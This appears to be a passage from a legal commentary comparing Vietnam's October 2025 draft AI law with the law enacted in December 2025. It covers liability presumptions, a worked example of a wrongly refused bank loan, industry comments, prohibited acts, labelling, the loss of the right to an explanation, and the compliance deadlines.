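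Under Article 47 of the draft, a claimant had to prove actual damage and a link with the operation of the AI system. The court could then presume that the system caused the damage, unless the defendant proved otherwise. This presumption seems to make sense only if the "link" means something less than causation, such as showing that the system handled the claimant's case. Otherwise the claimant would already have proved the cause. This step was easier for claimants in the 6 October version, which required them to prove the damage and that their claim was reasonable.

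Defendants had to hand over the technical information needed to show how the system worked and how they managed its risks. If they refused without good reason, or gave false or incomplete information, the court could count this against them. The court still had to protect trade secrets and personal data.

Article 48 made the developer, provider and deployer jointly liable when nobody could identify which company was at fault. Whoever paid could recover a share from the others according to their fault and their control over the risk. If a self-learning system had moved beyond the companies' control, each company's share depended on what it could reasonably have foreseen and what precautions it had taken.

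This rule could clash with the defence of full compliance. If the provider and deployer both proved that they had met every requirement, no one's fault could be identified, and Article 48 might still have made them pay. The wording allows that reading, but it also allows a better one, that Article 48 applied when someone had clearly made a mistake but nobody could tell who.

The draft also required providers and deployers of high-risk systems to hold liability insurance or equivalent financial security. The 6 October version had only encouraged this, and the enacted law does the same. Developers could also be jointly liable, but the draft did not require them to insure. Compulsory cover protects victims if a start-up goes bankrupt, but insurers would have had to price policies with almost no record of past claims.

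### A borrower wrongly refused

Suppose a bank uses a credit system that a Vietnamese firm built on a foreign company's general-purpose model. The system wrongly identifies a shopkeeper as a customer who once defaulted, and the bank refuses her a one-year loan of 500 million dong at 9%. She borrows elsewhere at 15% and pays an extra 30 million dong (a little over $1,000) in interest.

The foreign company had to give the Vietnamese firm documents and tools, including those needed to make the credit system explainable. It did not have to set up a legal entity in Vietnam just because it supplied the model, since that duty concerned high-risk systems. The Vietnamese firm had to classify the credit system, test it together with the model, complete the conformity assessment and build in logs. The bank had to monitor the system in use, make sure people could intervene and report the fault to the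 firm. Both the firm and the bank had to manage risk and carry insurance. The ban on fully automated decisions did not apply because it covered only state bodies, and even a state-owned bank is not a state body.

The shopkeeper would probably start by asking for an explanation, which might reveal the other customer's default in her file. In court she would have to prove the extra interest and show that the system had scored her application. The judge could then presume that the system's error caused the refusal. The bank could answer that her income was too low for the loan anyway. If she had found no other lender and never expanded her shop, her loss would be much harder to prove.

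If the bank could not rebut the presumption, the result would depend on what the companies could prove.

| What the evidence shows | Who would pay her under the draft |
|---|---|
| The firm skipped required tests, and the bank complied fully | The firm |
| Neither the firm nor the bank complied fully | The firm and the bank |
| Something went wrong, but nobody can tell whose fault it was | The firm, the bank and possibly the foreign company, jointly |
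| The firm and the bank both complied fully | Probably nobody, so she bears the loss |

If the bank paid all 30 million dong and the court found the firm 80% responsible, the bank could recover 24 million from it. The firm could not reduce what it owed the shopkeeper by blaming the foreign model. It might have tried to recover money from the foreign company afterwards, but the draft did not make clear whether the ban on blaming the model also blocked that claim.

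Under the enacted law, the bank would have to compensate her even if everyone had managed the system properly. The bank could recover the money from the firm if their contract provided for this, according to Conventus Law.

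## What did commenters ask for, and what changed before the law was passed?

The enacted law has 21 fewer articles than the draft. It leaves out whole subjects, including general-purpose models, but imposes some duties that the draft did not.

### From the workshop to the vote

Business people, academics, lawyers and journalists attended the Hanoi workshop on 15 October, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam needs legal framework for safe, transparent AI development*. *Vietnam's AI law* (Song, 2025) reported that Đậu Anh Tuấn, deputy secretary-general of the chamber of commerce VCCI, warned there that "legal rigidity will stifle creativity".

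Four organisations made detailed comments:

- FPT Software, a large Vietnamese software company, through its adviser on responsible AI, Trần Vũ Hà Minh;
- the law firm Lexcomm Vietnam;
- LuatVietnam, a legal database that runs its own AI legal assistant, whose director set out its requests in slides, Trần (2025), in *Góp ý Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*;
- EuroCham (2025), the European business chamber in Vietnam.

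None of the four represents patients, borrowers or workers, and most of their comments concern what companies would have to do.

The Government submitted its bill on 7 November, and the Minister presented it on 21 November. On 10 December, 429 of the 434 deputies taking part voted for it. The 90.7% reported in *National Assembly approves Vietnam's first AI law* (Hạ, 2025) must be the share of all deputies, because 429 is almost 99% of 434. The Assembly also amended the intellectual property law that day, according to *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VietnamPlus, 2025).

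Comparing the October draft with the December law does not show whether the Ministry made a given change before 7 November or the deputies made it afterwards. Several changes closely match a comment, but nothing in the law or the submissions connects the two, so the commenter may have had no influence.

### Changes before the workshop

The first version, of 29 September, reportedly restricted live biometric identification (recognising people by their faces or other physical features as they pass) and emotion recognition at work and in schools. The versions of 6 and 10 October mention neither. If the reports are right, the drafters removed two important protections against surveillance within a week.

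The 10 October draft dropped more rules that had been in the National Assembly's text of 6 October. The earlier text let the Prime Minister add systems to the banned list. It also let the authorities move a medium-risk system into the high-risk tier after a serious incident or a collective complaint, and gave companies five working days to report a change that raised a system's risk. Removing these rules gave companies more certainty but took away a quick way for the state to respond to new dangers.

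The pace of redrafting seems to have confused at least one commenter. FPT Software's submission cites the 10 October draft, but its references to Articles 13 and 14 match the 6 October version.

### The main differences

| Subject | Draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Four, with the top tier banned (Articles 10, 14) | Three, plus a list of prohibited acts (Articles 7, 9) |
| Medium-risk systems | Voluntary registration (Article 23) | Provider must notify the Ministry (Article 10) |
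| General-purpose models | Specific duties (Articles 20–22) | No specific duties |
| National commission | Chaired by the Prime Minister (Article 7) | None |
| Explanations | Reasons for a particular decision, on request (Article 12) | General public information (Article 14) |
| Insurance for high-risk systems | Compulsory, or equivalent security (Article 46) | Voluntary (Article 14) |
| Harm from a properly run high-risk system | Full compliance was a defence (Article 46) | Deployer pays (Article 29) |
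| Research | Exempt (Article 1) | No exemption |

### Classifying and checking systems

Lexcomm Vietnam was concerned that companies supplying thousands of models and systems worldwide would have to classify each one for Vietnam. It suggested limiting this duty to systems on the Prime Minister's high-risk list or likely to be added to it. Article 10 of the enacted law still requires every provider to classify its systems, but only medium-risk and high-risk systems need a classification file. The draft would have required this paperwork for lower-risk systems too, such as spam filters.

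FPT Software proposed a short notification before sale for systems that might be high-risk, instead of a strict licence. LuatVietnam also wanted more flexible checks that would not delay new products. The enacted law requires providers to notify the Ministry of medium-risk and high-risk systems, but high-risk systems still need a conformity assessment as well.

FPT Software also wanted companies to be free to hire outside assessors for risk classification, which would help small firms without their own specialists. Article 13 of the enacted law allows companies to use outside assessors for conformity assessment of high-risk systems that do not need compulsory certification, which has a similar practical benefit.

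FPT Software's other main request was for developers to have duties matching those of providers and deployers. It pointed out that providers and deployers often need the developer's help to manage risks, check training data or build in human control. Article 14 of the enacted law gives duties to the providers, deployers and users of high-risk systems, but none to developers. Article 12 still requires developers to act after a serious incident, but by then the harm may already have happened. EuroCham had asked for duties on users, and the law now requires users of high-risk systems to follow the operating instructions, report incidents and not tamper with the system.

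Under the draft, the Ministry's written answers on classification would have had legal force. The enacted law lets a provider ask only for "guidance", which Article 10 does not make binding. A company that consults the Ministry therefore has less protection if an inspector later disagrees with the advice. The enacted law also drops the "silence is consent" option.

The enacted law gives small firms more practical help than the draft did. FPT Software cited an estimate that nearly 170,000 Vietnamese businesses, about 18% of the total, already used AI. Since many start with a chatbot, the company wanted early official guidance on using chatbots properly. It also suggested copying Singapore's AI Verify, a framework for testing AI systems. The draft already offered free compliance templates. Article 25 of the enacted law adds self-assessment tools, training and advice for start-ups and small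 firms.

### What the law prohibits

Lexcomm Vietnam found several of the draft's bans too vague. It saw no way to measure a "loss of autonomy" caused by manipulation, and knew of no definition of social scoring in Vietnamese law. It also wanted the ban on dangerous fake content to clearly target people who use AI to make or spread it.

Article 7 of the enacted law fits this last request, because it prohibits acts instead of a class of systems. The new wording of the ban on manipulation is more precise but much narrower. It covers deliberate and systematic deception that uses forgeries or simulations of real people or events and causes serious harm. The ban might not cover a gambling app that learns when each player is most likely to keep betting, because the app does not have to imitate anyone.

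Lexcomm Vietnam had asked for social scoring to be defined or better worded, but the enacted law no longer mentions it. Article 7 still prohibits using AI for anything that is already illegal, which covers social scoring only if another law forbids it.

Removing the ban on face databases probably matters less, because it covered only unlawfully gathered pictures, and Article 7 of the enacted law prohibits collecting or using data for AI in breach of data protection law. The clause on opposing the state was also removed, but the general ban on illegal uses probably covers much of the same conduct, since Vietnam's Penal Code has its own offences against the state.

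EuroCham asked for specific protection for children. The enacted law names children, along with the elderly, disabled people and ethnic minorities, in its ban on exploiting vulnerable groups. It adds bans on disabling human control of an AI system, hiding information that the law requires companies to disclose, and removing compulsory labels.

### Labels and explanations

The first version of the bill required the Government to issue rules on how to label AI content and on reasonable exemptions. The law firm Lexcomm Vietnam noticed that the labelling article no longer mentioned these rules and asked whether companies could now choose their own methods. Article 51 of the draft still required the Government to write rules on labelling, but it did not mention exemptions. Lexcomm also wanted Vietnam to accept invisible watermarks, as it said the EU does, so that international companies would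 not need a separate method for Vietnam. LuatVietnam asked how much AI involvement would require a label.

Article 11 of the enacted law addresses much of this by dividing the duties between providers and deployers. The provider must add a machine-readable mark to AI-made sound, images and video, and an invisible watermark could meet that requirement. The deployer must tell the public when content, including text, could mislead people about real events or persons. A company that uses AI to correct the grammar in a press release would therefore normally not need to label it.

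LuatVietnam also wanted the law to require AI products to cite their sources and to set clearer boundaries between the intellectual property rights of developers, providers and deployers. The enacted law does neither.

Lexcomm Vietnam asked where an affected person should send a request for an explanation and how long a company would have to answer. The final law removed the right to an explanation instead of adding a procedure. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must give users and affected persons public information about how the system works in general and warn them of its risks. The shopkeeper whom a bank wrongly refused could learn that its software considers past defaults, but she would have no right under this law to learn that it had counted another customer's default against her. Losing this right is probably the most serious loss for individuals in the enacted law, because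 many people cannot challenge an error they can't discover.

Companies gained more protection for their information. Lexcomm Vietnam had asked for safeguards for trade secrets and intellectual property during inspections. Article 31 of the enacted law requires officials to keep technical files, training data, source code and algorithms confidential, and to request only what they need.

The rules for public bodies also changed. The draft banned fully automated decisions unless sectoral laws provided otherwise. Article 27 of the enacted law requires the responsible official to review the AI's results, with no exception for sectoral laws. The draft also contradicted itself on impact assessments, and Article 27 resolves this by requiring them only for high-risk systems and others that significantly affect rights, fairness or the public interest. Agencies may now omit trade secrets and personal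 data, as well as state secrets, from the published reports.

### Models, the commission and computing

None of the four commenters asked the Ministry to delete the rules on general-purpose models. Lexcomm Vietnam wanted Vietnam to identify systemic risk the way the EU does, and to give model companies as much time to prepare as makers of high-risk systems get. The enacted law has no rules on general-purpose models and mentions them only as a technology that the state should develop.

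This eases the burden on the large foreign companies that make most of these models but makes things harder for Vietnamese firms that build on them. These firms must now negotiate with the model makers for documents and tools, and they are still responsible for their own systems.

The removal of the national commission matters less to companies, since the Ministry would have done most of the daily work anyway. Article 30 of the enacted law makes the Ministry the lead agency under the Government, but there is now no dedicated body to settle disputes between ministries. The law keeps the one-stop portal and the development fund. The Minister of Science and Technology now issues the national ethics framework, which is voluntary for private companies, including those with high-risk systems.

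The enacted law also contains a significant duty that was not in the October draft. Under Article 16, important AI applications in essential sectors must run on the national AI infrastructure if they are on a list issued by the Prime Minister. That infrastructure can include private facilities, so the applications would not necessarily have to run on state servers. Depending on the list, a hospital or bank could still have to move its AI system. People who commented on the October draft had no chance to object to this duty.

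### Foreign companies, researchers and open source

Foreign providers need less of a presence in Vietnam under the enacted law than under the draft. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires only a legal contact point, unless the system must be certified before use. In that case the provider needs a commercial presence or authorised representative. A small foreign company with a medium-risk chatbot no longer needs anyone in the country.

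The enacted law is also less clear about activities abroad. The draft expressly covered activities elsewhere that affected people in Vietnam, while the enacted law applies to foreign organisations involved in AI activities "in Vietnam". It presumably covers a foreign company that sells a system to Vietnamese customers, but it is much less certain whether it covers a foreign employer that uses AI abroad to assess applicants living in Vietnam.

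The enacted law removed the draft's exemptions for researchers and exempts only activities exclusively for defence, security and state cryptography. EuroCham had asked for the law to have a wider scope, arguing that excluding AI projects not yet on the market could leave a legal gap. The change may have little effect on ordinary laboratory work, because providers' main duties begin when they put a system into service. But the general prohibitions now apply to researchers too, and the law specifically bans using research or testing as a cover for illegal acts.

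The definition of a provider also no longer includes an exception for non-commercial open-source releases. A volunteer who offers a free chatbot under her own name might therefore have to classify it and notify the Ministry. Officials would be sensible to leave such projects alone, but the wording does not require them to.

### Liability and fines

At the workshop, VCCI's Đậu Anh Tuấn called for clear accountability along the whole AI supply chain. Article 29 of the enacted law provides this in one case. The deployer must pay for harm from a properly run high-risk system, with the same exceptions the Civil Code makes for sources of extreme danger. A large bank can insist on a contract that lets it recover the compensation from the provider, but a small clinic that buys standard software probably can't.

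The enacted law helps victims by dropping the draft's defence of full compliance, but it also drops the draft's special rules on proof and joint liability, leaving these matters to the general law. It does have a special rule for hacking: the intruder pays compensation, together with the provider or deployer if their own fault let the intruder in.

Neither the draft nor the enacted law sets a maximum fine. According to Baker McKenzie, the first published version would have let the authorities base fines for serious violations by large organisations on a percentage of their global revenue. The 10 October draft dropped that method and left penalties to the Government and existing law. Without a link to revenue, a fine that would ruin a start-up might hardly affect a multinational. The October draft also allowed compensation for harm from high-risk systems to exceed the Civil Code's usual maximum,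 but the enacted law does not repeat this.

### When the duties begin

The enacted law took effect two months later than the draft proposed, but it dropped the draft's delays for the bans and for new high-risk systems. It also gives existing systems much less time to comply.

| What the date applies to | Draft | Enacted law | How much earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | 1 January 2027 | 1 March 2026 | 10 months |
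| New high-risk systems | 1 July 2027 | 1 March 2026 | 16 months |
| Existing high-risk systems in health, education and finance | About 1 July 2029 | 1 September 2027 | 22 months |
| Other existing high-risk systems | About 1 July 2029 | 1 March 2027 | 28 months |

The grace periods in the enacted law cover every AI system that was in operation before 1 March 2026, including medium-risk ones. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law foundation and outlook* (2026) gives the same two deadlines. During these periods, a system may keep running unless the authorities find a risk of serious damage, in which case they can have it suspended or shut down. Article 35 postpones "compliance obligations" but doesn't mention the prohibited acts, so a company would be unwise to assume it could continue a banned use until 2027.

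FPT Software suggested allowing 12 to 18 months for systems already in use when the classification criteria came out to comply, and the enacted law gives 12 or 18 months. But that period began when the law took effect, before the criteria existed. The Prime Minister's list of high-risk systems took effect only on 15 August 2026, which left most owners of listed systems six and a half months to comply. FPT Software also asked for an early timetable for the list, but the law did not set one.
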